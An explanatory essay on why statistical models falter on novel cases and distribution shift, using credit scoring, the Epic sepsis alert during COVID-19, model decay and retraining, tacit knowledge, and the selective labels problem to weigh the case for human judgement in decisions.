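# Machine analysis of past records in new situations, and the role of human judgement

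## The claim and the concepts behind it

Banks, hospitals, parole boards and benefits offices use statistical models to help them decide about people. The models draw on records of earlier cases: who repaid a loan, which patients recovered, which prisoners offended again after release. A common argument holds that such models fail when a case is new, and that a person should therefore stay in the decision. People usually put this forward as a single thought, but it contains four claims:

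1. Models learn from the past.
2. Records hold only part of what people know.
3. New cases therefore defeat models.
4. People should therefore keep a say in the decision.

Each of these claims can be true while the next one is false, so evidence for the first, which hardly anyone disputes, barely supports the fourth.

*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, an opinion column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, makes a strong version of the argument. It claims that AI is "necessarily always backward looking" because its outputs depend on the data that went into it, whereas people can reason "counter-to-data" by holding a belief that existing evidence makes implausible and running an experiment to produce new evidence. The column's example is Airbnb, whose founders had no data to suggest that travellers would sleep in strangers' homes and built a platform to find out.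 *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) also rejects the view that AI will replace human decision-making under uncertainty.

### Where the questions came from

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both have the same fixed information and the question has only a few possible answers. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces the question back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess asked whether "scientific methods" could help a parole board. Psychologists also disagreed about what a group's record implies about one of its members. For example, if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, Gordon Allport, writing in 1942, thought it plainly wrong to infer that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so.

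In the 1950s the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi asked how people manage to ride bicycles when they cannot state the rule that keeps them upright. He called the knowledge they use but have not stated *tacit knowledge*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom the RAND Corporation hired as a consultant in 1964, asked whether a computer program could ever contain such knowledge. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what work remains for a human operator once automation has taken over the routine part, and how well the operator can do it. Machine learning then reopened Dreyfus's question. Fjelland (2020) explains in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* that a neural network can learn a skill from examples without explicit instructions. This leaves open how much it matters that nobody can write the instructions down.

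### A loan officer and a credit score

A loan officer reads an applicant's income and debt figures, asks him about his new job, and decides whether to approve the loan. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) calls this way of deciding a judgmental system. In a credit-scoring system, a statistical model weighs the information instead.

The builder of such a model fits its parameters to *training data*, a set of past cases. For a study, the Federal Reserve obtained the credit records of 301,536 people as of 30 June 2003, and of the same people as of 31 December 2004. The earlier records describe each borrower, and the later ones show who had fallen seriously behind. By the later date, 15,743 people no longer had an active record, some because they had died. All of this is *codified data*, meaning information in fixed fields, categories or text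 that a machine can read. The credit bureau supplied 312 summary figures, such as the age of a person's oldest account. They cover only credit, so they don't include the new job.

A *model* is the formula that turns such a description into a number. The builder cuts each characteristic into ranges. For the share of a credit limit in use, the ranges might be below 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, and above 90 percent. A statistical procedure, usually logistic regression, then works out how many points each range deserves. In outline:

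$$\log\frac{P(\text{repays})}{P(\text{defaults})} = b_0 + b_1(x_1) + b_2(x_2) + \dots + b_k(x_k)$$

Here $x_1$ is the range into which the applicant falls on the first characteristic, $b_1(x_1)$ is the number of points for that range, and $k$, the number of characteristics, is typically between eight and fifteen. The model "learned" from the past only in the sense that past cases fixed the values of the $b$ terms. The builder needs many defaulters to fix these values well, and a traditional rule of thumb is at least 1,500. She then tries the formula on a hold-out sample, which is a set of cases she did not use in the fitting. This is a real test, but the held-back cases come from the same sample and the same months as the rest, so a good result does not show whether the formula works on new kinds of case.

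A *prediction* is the formula's output for one applicant. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *What is a credit score?* defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour. Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, told Federal Reserve researchers that about 40 percent of new accounts that went to people with scores below 520 later turned bad, which includes falling at least ninety days behind, compared with under 1 percent at scores of 760 or more.

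A *decision* is what the lender does about an applicant's estimated chance of default. It depends on how the lender values gains and losses, which records of past borrowers don't show. Suppose a bank earns 500 dollars on a loan that is repaid and loses 4,500 on one that is not. Lending pays on average only if the chance of default is below 500/(500 + 4,500), or 10 percent. A second bank that charges more and earns 1,000 dollars, with the same loss on a default, can accept a chance of up to about 18 percent. The first bank would refuse an applicant with a 12 percent chance of default and the second would approve the loan, without either making a statistical mistake. In the United States, each lender sets its own cut-off.

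### Three ways for a case to be new

A *novel case* is a kind of case that appears rarely or never in the training data. The definition covers situations that have little in common with each other.

Sometimes the kind of case is familiar and only the values are extreme, as when a loan applicant owes ten times as much as anyone in the training data. The formula includes debt, so it still returns a score. But if the builder divided debt into ranges, this applicant gets the same points as everyone else in the top range, and nobody has a record to check whether he should. A formula that uses the raw amount extends the trend beyond the largest debt in the data, which is also a guess.

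A case can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. This is common. Ten characteristics with four ranges each allow 1,048,576 combinations, so a sample of 301,536 people must leave at least 70% of them empty. A scoring model is therefore used on new combinations every day. It scores each one by adding up points, which assumes that the effect of each characteristic doesn't depend on the others. That is often close enough, but it goes wrong when characteristics interact. For example, five new accounts may mean little for someone with twenty years of clean credit history and a great deal for someone who began to borrow last spring. Builders deal with some of this by fitting separate formulas for different groups of borrowers. The column in Communications of the ACM gives an example from language models, which learn from large bodies of text. Researchers gave the models an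 alphabet with a few letters swapped and asked which letter came next. The models often failed where people did not, even though the letters and the task were familiar.

The remaining possibility is an event that nobody had listed. For example, the town's largest employer might announce that it will close. The loan officer hears the news on the radio, but the credit record has no field for it. Facts available to a person but not to the model are called *private information*. The closure is outside the model, but it is hardly new to the loan officer, because factories have closed before and she knows what tends to follow. In the year Airbnb began, however, an applicant's plan to pay off her mortgage by renting her spare room to strangers through a website would have been new to both the loan officer and the model.

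The case for human judgement looks much stronger in the example of the closed factory than in that of the spare room. The column's argument would be that people can reason from causes about things without precedent, and can experiment. A loan officer with half an hour for the file can perhaps reason from causes, but she can hardly experiment.

### Where the person stands

With a *human in the loop*, a person must or can act before an automated decision takes effect. In the simplest form, the loan officer sees the score and approves or refuses every loan herself. She *overrides* the model when she decides against its recommendation. With a *human on the loop*, the system approves and refuses loans by itself while a supervisor watches the results and can stop it. She might notice a strange run of refusals, but most applicants will have had their answer before she looks. Under *full automation*,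 nobody approves or watches the decisions, though someone may handle complaints afterwards.

Lenders also combine these arrangements. In *deferral*, a system can decide most cases and hand certain ones to a person. The Federal Reserve describes a rough version that sorts by type of loan, with scoring for the large volume of consumer credit and human judgement for the few multimillion-dollar loans to larger businesses, whose terms and circumstances tend to be unique.

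The arrangement in force is not always obvious. A German woman, OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the European Union's Court of Justice (CJEU), records SCHUFA's position that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. On that account, a person at the lender was involved in the decision, or at least could have been. The Wiesbaden court that heard her case doubted this because it thought SCHUFA's score normally determines whether and how a lender will deal with someone. It asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

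Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the agency clearly produced its scores automatically, but that it was much less clear whether a score was a decision. The Court ruled that a score is a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the order reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. Predictions and decisions are still different things in statistics, but European law can count a prediction as the decision if the person who receives it adds too little.

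### How the claims come apart

People and machines both learn from the past. The Federal Reserve observes that judgmental lending and credit scoring both assume that past experience can predict future performance. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who made the same point about doctors in 1952. Critics told Hill that each patient is unique, so a statistician had nothing to count. He replied that the clinician would then have nothing to go on either, since she too chooses a treatment based on what she has seen happen before, "in only two or three cases or in a score".

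Learning from the past does not imply that the records are incomplete. A blackjack rule fitted to a long record of hands from an honest casino comes entirely from the past, yet the dealer has no further information about the next card. In lending, and in most work with people, the records do leave out relevant information, and more data may not fix this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that practitioners with very many variables may wrongly conclude that missing data are no longer a problem.

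Incomplete records can still be good enough for new cases. Expert Go players often could not explain why a position was strong except to say that it had "good shape", so no written record held what they knew. Fjelland grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, acquired this kind of tacit knowledge, and almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. He cautions that a board game is an idealised world, far from the one people live in. That is fair, but there is also evidence from messier settings. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, compared how well language models and 346 managers predicted which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise more money. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the outcome,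 human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45 and the best model scored 0.74. The projects were probably similar to earlier ones, since crowdfunding pages resemble one another, so the result counts against the claim only on the loosest reading of "new".

The narrower readings also need care, because evidence about them dates quickly. The column in Communications of the ACM relied partly on the ARC puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. People clearly outperformed every model on these puzzles at the time, but later models have scored much higher on the original set.

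Even if a new case does defeat the model, a person will not necessarily do better. If outcomes bear no resemblance to past experience, Recht writes, the clinician and the actuary are both "stuck". A person who does better than the model on some cases also has to know which ones. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) considers someone who must combine her own judgement with an AI's prediction without knowing how reliable the prediction is. She can be confident of gaining from the combination mainly when the two err in opposite directions. In the forecasting data the paper examines, people and language models tended to err in the same direction. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which concerns unemployment benefits, calls the human in the loop a common approach that can fail in two familiar ways. People may rely too heavily on the machine's suggestions, or they may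 dismiss useful ones.

The claim that people should keep a say can also be held without the other three. Someone might hold that a borrower is owed a hearing by another person, whatever the error rates. European law already gives this view some support. The European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, applies from 20 November 2026. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* summarises that a consumer can ask for human intervention when a lender assesses her creditworthiness by automated means. This includes a clear explanation, a chance to give her own view, and a review of the decision. She does not have to show that her case is unusual or that the score is wrong.

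## Why accuracy falls when the world changes

The claim that new cases defeat models has a precise version, which concerns a model's average error over many cases. Write $x$ for the recorded signs of a case, such as an applicant's debts or a patient's temperature, and $y$ for the outcome. A distribution is an account of how often each combination of signs and outcome turns up. Call the one behind the training data $P$ and the one the model meets in use $Q$. For a model $h$, and a loss $\ell$ that puts a price on each mistake, the expected errors are

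$$R_P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],\qquad R_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are error rates. The lender's hold-out sample estimates $R_P$, but the error the lender will face in use is $R_Q$. The two can differ when $P$ and $Q$ differ, which is called *distribution shift*.

### What can change

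The training distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is the mix of cases, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the link between signs and outcomes.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes but the relationship between their features and the outcome stays the same. Suppose 90% of a lender's past borrowers were salaried and 10% were self-employed, and its model is wrong about 5% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed. The overall error rate is 6.5%. If a new branch attracts equal numbers of each, the error rate there will be 12.5%, although the rate within each group is the same as before.

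In *concept shift*, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives an example from predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a model learns to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital then adopts a policy of testing more patients, an order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis, but the model still gives it the same weight.

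A change in outcome rates is easier to see if one factors the other way, as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. In *label shift*, also called target shift, $P(y)$ changes while the signs that go with each outcome stay the same. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) connects this with situations where the outcome causes the signs, as a disease causes a fever. It can serve as a rough picture of a recession too. Suppose defaults double from 5% to 10% of loans, but defaulters look on paper just as defaulters always did. Bayes' rule then multiplies every applicant's odds of default by

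$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.05/0.95}\approx 2.1.$$

An applicant who had a 6% chance of default now has about a 12% chance. A bank that breaks even at 10% will approve him by mistake unless it corrects its scores. So label shift changes $P(y\mid x)$ as well, but the change is regular enough that one number can correct it.

### Reweighting the old cases

Under covariate shift, old records can reveal the error on the new mix. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the frequencies of a set of signs in training and in use. Since the link is the same in both,

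$$R_Q(h)=\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right].$$

*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this method to Shimodaira (2000). In the lending example, each salaried borrower gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each self-employed borrower gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error on the old records is 12.5%, the correct figure for the new branch. The builder can also fit a new model to the weighted records. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) points out that she can estimate the weights from the signs alone, without waiting to see who defaults.

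Weighting reduces the effective number of records, because a tenth of them now stands for half of the borrowers. A standard formula divides the number of records by the average squared weight, which makes 10,000 weighted records equivalent to about 3,600 unweighted ones. The theoretical guarantees for reweighting also depend on the average squared weight, and *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* describes these guarantees as extremely loose in most cases.

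If the lender had never lent to a self-employed person, $p(x)$ would be zero for that group and the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ would be undefined. With no records to weight, the weighted average would leave out half of the new borrowers. A very small $p(x)$ is nearly as serious a problem. With one self-employed borrower among 10,000, the weight is 5,000, so half of the estimate depends on whether that one person repaid. Much of the literature avoids this problem by assuming that the ratio has an upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) tries to remove that assumption, but the ratio still has to exist. No weighting scheme can account for a kind of case with no past records, which is a novel case in the strictest sense.

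Weighting is easier under label shift. The weights are $q(y)/p(y)$, so a yes-or-no outcome needs only two of them, and both exist as long as the records contain some of each outcome. Weights are harder to estimate for continuous outcomes, such as the size of a loss, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes this problem as comparatively underexplored.

### A ceiling on the new error

How bad can the new error get if the builder knows the outcomes of old cases only? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answered this for yes-or-no predictions by a model from a fixed class $H$, such as all scoring formulas of a certain form:

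$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

$R_P(h)$ is the error on the old kind of case.

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)$ measures how much the two populations differ in ways that models in $H$ can detect. For any two of these models, their predictions differ on some fraction of old cases and some fraction of new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of models. It depends only on the signs. One can roughly estimate such a distance by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and seeing how well it does.

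$\lambda$ is the lowest sum of errors on $P$ and $Q$ that any single model in $H$ can reach. If the meaning of lactate orders has changed, perhaps no single formula does well both before and after the change, and $\lambda$ is large. According to the paper, when $\lambda$ is large one cannot expect to find a good model by training on the old cases alone.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On new cases, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate on new cases exceeds their rate on old cases by at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$. On old cases, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

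With an old error of 6.5%, half the divergence at 8% and $\lambda$ at 4%, the new error is at most 18.5%. It may be below this ceiling, and even below the old error. Because $\lambda$ includes errors on $Q$, nobody can calculate the ceiling until some outcomes of new cases are known, unless they assume that $\lambda$ is small.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method can get around these terms in general. In one of its examples, translated into lending, every past borrower owed 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 dollars and so on, and repaid, while every new applicant owes 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 and so on, and will default. No amount of debt occurs in both groups, so the assumption of an unchanged link between debt and repayment holds trivially. The two groups are also close by the divergence measure. Yet a model that learned from the past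 borrowers will be wrong about almost every new applicant. The paper also shows that reweighting can greatly increase the error in some tasks and greatly reduce it in others, even when the training data look the same in both.

Real debts don't behave like that, but a lender can rule the example out only by using knowledge about debt that isn't in the records.

### An alert that meets a new virus

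An alert that warns nurses about sepsis might have a *sensitivity* of 80% and a *specificity* of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis that it flags, and specificity is the share of other patients that it does not flag. If 6% of patients have sepsis, about 14% of all patients will trigger the alert, and about 34% of the alerts will be correct.

Then a new virus makes fever common among patients who don't have sepsis, and specificity falls to 75%. Now about 28% of patients trigger the alert, and only 17% of alerts are right. The alert still catches 48 sepsis patients in every thousand patients, but nurses must check about six alerts to find one of them, up from three. The table also shows that the alert rate could reach 28% if the alert worked exactly as before but far more patients had sepsis.

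| Per 1,000 patients | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share who trigger it | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 60 | 48 | 94 | 14% | 34% |
| New virus, specificity 75% | 60 | 48 | 235 | 28% | 17% |
| More sepsis, specificity 90% | 260 | 208 | 74 | 28% | 74% |

A hospital that counts only its alerts can't tell the last two rows apart.

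The old data lack the answer whether or not the record has a field for the virus, but the field affects how one classifies the change. If there is no field, fever has become a weaker sign of sepsis, so the link has changed. If there is one, the link may be stable for patients with the virus, but $p(x)$ is zero for all of them in the old data.

### The Epic sepsis alert in spring 2020

Something like this happened to the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that the health-records company Epic Systems built and hundreds of US hospitals used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the coefficients of the model's first version as static, so that version could not adapt to the pandemic.

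Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at a threshold score of 6 and aligned each hospital's data by the date of its first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, 953 of 10,159 patients a day triggered an alert, or 9%. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. Between those two points, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Five weeks after the first case, the share of patients triggering an alert was 23%.

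Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed the problem without these figures. They complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the alert levels "felt untenable" to the nurses.

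The study doesn't establish that the model became less accurate when the world changed, because it did not measure accuracy. According to the study, the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to trigger an alert. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts, but among only 6,634 patients, or 14%. The rise from 14% to 21% must come from higher scores among the patients in the beds. The alert counts don't show whether those patients were developing sepsis or merely had COVID-19. The study also notes that even correct alerts can disrupt a ward that lacks the staff to respond.

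The Epic sepsis model was weak in any case. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model's AUROC was 0.62 on scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on scores from before doctors had shown any sign of treating it. Epic had developed the model on data from three other health organisations. Some of its poor performance may therefore have come from its move to a new place, years before the pandemic, and some from the model mostly picking up what doctors already suspected.

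### How quickly models decay

Recent measurements range from almost no loss of accuracy in ten years to total failure within one. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found little loss among intensive-care patients in Hong Kong. The researchers trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all of them on patients from 2018. The model with the oldest data predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the newest. The model trained on 2013 data did best. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* tested a model that predicts death after surgery in live use and found a statistically significant but modest fall in accuracy, even though the live test covered only inpatients and the original data had included outpatients too.

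By contrast, *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) used a classifier to predict engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Over 52 weeks without retraining, the classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The difference is plausible because the signs that a patient is dying probably change more slowly than what people discuss online.

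Whether a model stays accurate also depends on the measure. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital in Perth, Australia, to predict which patients would be admitted. They then tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the original visits and averaged 0.875 on the later ones, so it improved by that measure. But the hospital adds up the predicted probabilities to plan its beds, and the average error in that daily total rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds. The starting error was artificially low because it was measured on the years used to fit the model, but the growth in error was real, and it was worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave.

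The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every patient's true chance of admission drops by a third, the order stays the same but the predicted total is far too high. The model's *calibration*, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and how often the events happen, had worsened. Anyone who compares a score with a cut-off, as the bank does, relies on calibration. The Hong Kong test of predicted deaths reported only ranking, so it doesn't rule out a similar loss of calibration.

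The Perth team also trained a classifier to distinguish the 2016–17 visits from the later ones, much as the Ben-David bound suggests. Its AUROC was 0.701, so the populations differed noticeably, although the ranking still worked.

### What retraining repairs

Retraining on recent cases is the usual remedy, and it often works. On Stack Exchange, performance jumped after each quarterly retraining. In Perth, retraining cut the average error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, with no detectable difference between quarterly and half-yearly updates, but the error still grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues suggest this happened because each update used all the data since 2016, so a large recent change was a small part of the total. A shorter window would give the change more weight but leave fewer cases to train on.

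Epic revised its alert more thoroughly, releasing a second version in 2022 that hospitals tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, with the old version running silently alongside. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic also changed the type of model. Even so, at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

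Retraining also has to wait for outcomes. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months of that study. At this rate, collecting the 1,500 bad outcomes that credit scorers use as a rule of thumb for building a model would take more than four months, and the nurses at Michigan had lost patience within one month. Updating a model may take fewer cases than building one, but there are hardly any in the first weeks of a new disease. Loan outcomes take even longer to arrive. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) report in an unreviewed preprint, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, that yearly retraining raised the average AUROC of a default model from 0.61 to 0.66. But they trained the model for 2015 on loans issued up to the end of 2014, and a real lender would not yet have known the outcomes of many of those loans.

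Recent data without outcomes are a poor substitute for data with them. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. In every 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, of whom 11 were expected to have sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms. Adding the records of 1,500 recent patients, without their outcomes, to the training of a model that used data up to 2016 barely changed how many cases it missed.

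Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether builders of language and image models could predict change instead of waiting for it. A model trained on news from January 2012 did about 30% worse on later months than one they updated monthly, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the actual text a lower probability. They tried to prepare models for future data by averaging the parameters of past versions, or by extrapolating from the change between one version and the next. No method consistently beat simply using the latest version. When they extrapolated for news summaries, the best step was often small, or even backwards. The models were small by current standards, with at most 770 million parameters, but models of any size face the same problem, because without an assumption about how the world changes, the future can differ from the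 past in any way.

Sometimes the model causes the next shift. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) treats the new distribution as a function of the model, because people adapt to the rule used to judge them. Borrowers who learn that a low card balance earns points will pay down the card before they apply, whether or not they have become safer. The lender can retrain on these borrowers, but the next applicants can then adapt to the new formula.

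Each update also costs money, so *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a trade-off between that cost and the accuracy lost by waiting. Calculating this trade-off requires forecasting how well the current model and its future replacements will perform, and an abrupt change can make that forecast inaccurate too.

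## What records leave out

Retraining helps only if the newer records contain the relevant facts, and often they don't. Before a fact can reach the training data, someone has to notice it, record it in machine-readable form, and file it under a heading, and information can be lost at each step. A model can therefore be wrong about a case even when the world hasn't changed.

### Knowledge that nobody stated

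In 1966, Polanyi summed up his view of tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how. Polanyi also held that all knowledge has tacit roots, which would mean that no record is complete. That may be true, but it is too general to help a hospital decide which of its records to distrust.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser from published descriptions. He found no team that had succeeded from written accounts alone. The successful teams had all been in touch with someone who had a working laser, and some teams failed even then. One electrical lead had to be short, and a builder could copy it from a working machine without knowing that its length mattered. Collins later found something similar with sapphire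 crystals. Western laboratories had failed for years to reproduce a Moscow team's measurements and had begun to doubt the results. Trust returned only when Russian and Western scientists made the measurements together.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted unstated knowledge by the reason it stays unstated. People could put *relational* tacit knowledge into words but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, assume that everyone already knows it or, as with the lead, not realise that it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains. A physicist can write equations for how a bicycle stays upright, but no rider can use them while balancing. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. To cycle through traffic, for example, a rider must know what drivers in that town expect of each other. Collins could not see how anyone would write this kind of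 knowledge down, and he thought people acquired it only by living among those who had it.

Knowledge that nobody has stated can sometimes still be put into words. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita was designing a home bread machine that wouldn't knead properly. One of the developers, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to the head baker of a hotel in Osaka and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials, which included adding ribs inside the machine, the team had a prototype that reproduced this movement. The baker's skill was somatic, but an observer who knew what the engineers needed could still describe enough of it for them to reproduce it in a machine.

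### Local facts and broad categories

Other knowledge is easy to state but too specific to have its own field in a record. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek called it knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples was the estate agent, who makes a living from knowing about temporary opportunities. Hayek argued that statistics can't convey such knowledge to a central planner, because statisticians arrive at totals by ignoring small differences, such as those in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

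Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn from prices what was scarce elsewhere, rather than have an official check a planner's decisions. Prices are records too, and the price a buyer pays for a house reflects what she thought of the view, even if no field describes the view. A model trained on sale prices therefore benefits from the local knowledge of thousands of buyers, but only as an average. It learns what three-bedroom houses on a street usually fetch, but it can't identify which of two such houses has the view.

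A worse problem, which the political scientist James Scott described in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is that people who act on a thin record can destroy some of what it leaves out. From the late eighteenth century, German foresters measured forests by the timber they would yield, and replanted them as rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well. Later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and wildlife that the soil needed but that weren't in their tables. It took the foresters decades to discover the damage.

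Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied the categories used in records in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), with the international classification of diseases as a main example. Such a classification needs a place for cases that don't fit, usually a code for "other", so patients with little in common can end up under the same code. In the first weeks of a new disease, a hospital clerk has to choose from codes that predate it. The clerk therefore records the patient as an example of something familiar, and anyone who compares the new records with the old ones may see nothing unusual.

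Neither book measures how much accuracy a model loses through coarse categories. The loss depends on the task. Credit files use crude categories, for example, but credit scores still separate good borrowers from bad ones quite well.

### Records of what the institution did

A medical record describes both the patient and what the staff did and when. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber (2018) used laboratory tests from two Boston hospitals to compare two ways of predicting whether a patient would be alive three years later. One used the result of a test. The other used only the timing of the order, such as the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors repeated the test. For most of the tests they could compare, the timing was the better predictor.

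A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient. The record has no field for that worry, but the time of the order is evidence of it. Records therefore capture some of a doctor's unstated judgement, and a model can learn from it.

This makes the model look more capable than it is, as may have happened with the Epic sepsis alert. Images can contain the same kind of trace. Surgeons tend to mark the moles that concern them, and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, in a column for Communications of the ACM, mentions a commercially approved melanoma detection system that surgical ink easily misled, even when the mole next to the ink was harmless.

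A hospital that relies on its doctors' judgement in this way still needs the doctors. If the model decided whom to test at night, the time of an order would lose much of its meaning, as lactate orders did under the wider testing policy.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. A lender finds out who defaults only among the people it lent to, and a court finds out who offends on bail only among the defendants it released. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict.

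Let $D=1$ mean that a loan officer approved the applicant. The records give $P(y\mid x, D=1)$, the probability of outcome $y$ given the recorded signs $x$ among approved applicants. A lender that wants to score everybody needs $P(y\mid x)$, the same probability among all applicants. The two are equal if the officer decided on $x$ alone, but they usually differ if she also used information that wasn't recorded and bears on repayment.

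Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical in the file. Half have steady jobs and would default 5% of the time, while the other half have insecure jobs and would default 25% of the time. The file doesn't mention jobs, but the loan officer asks about them. She approves everyone in the first group and a random fifth of the second.

| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among the approved | Defaults if she approved everyone |
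|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 500 | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Shaky job | 500 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 150 |

In the records, 50 of 600 borrowers defaulted, or about 8.3%. The bank from the first section, which earns 500 dollars on a good loan and loses 4,500 on a bad one, breaks even at a default rate of 10%. A model trained on these records would therefore approve all 1,000 applicants, of whom 15% would default. The officer's loans earned the bank an average of 83 dollars each, while the model's would lose an average of 250, because the records it was trained on include the results of her loans but not what she asked the applicants.

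A hold-out sample wouldn't reveal the problem, since it would come from the same 600 borrowers. Reweighting wouldn't help either, because the weights depend on the recorded signs, which are the same for everyone here. The records don't show whether the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, so the true default rate could be anything from 5%, if all of them had repaid, to 45%, if all had defaulted.

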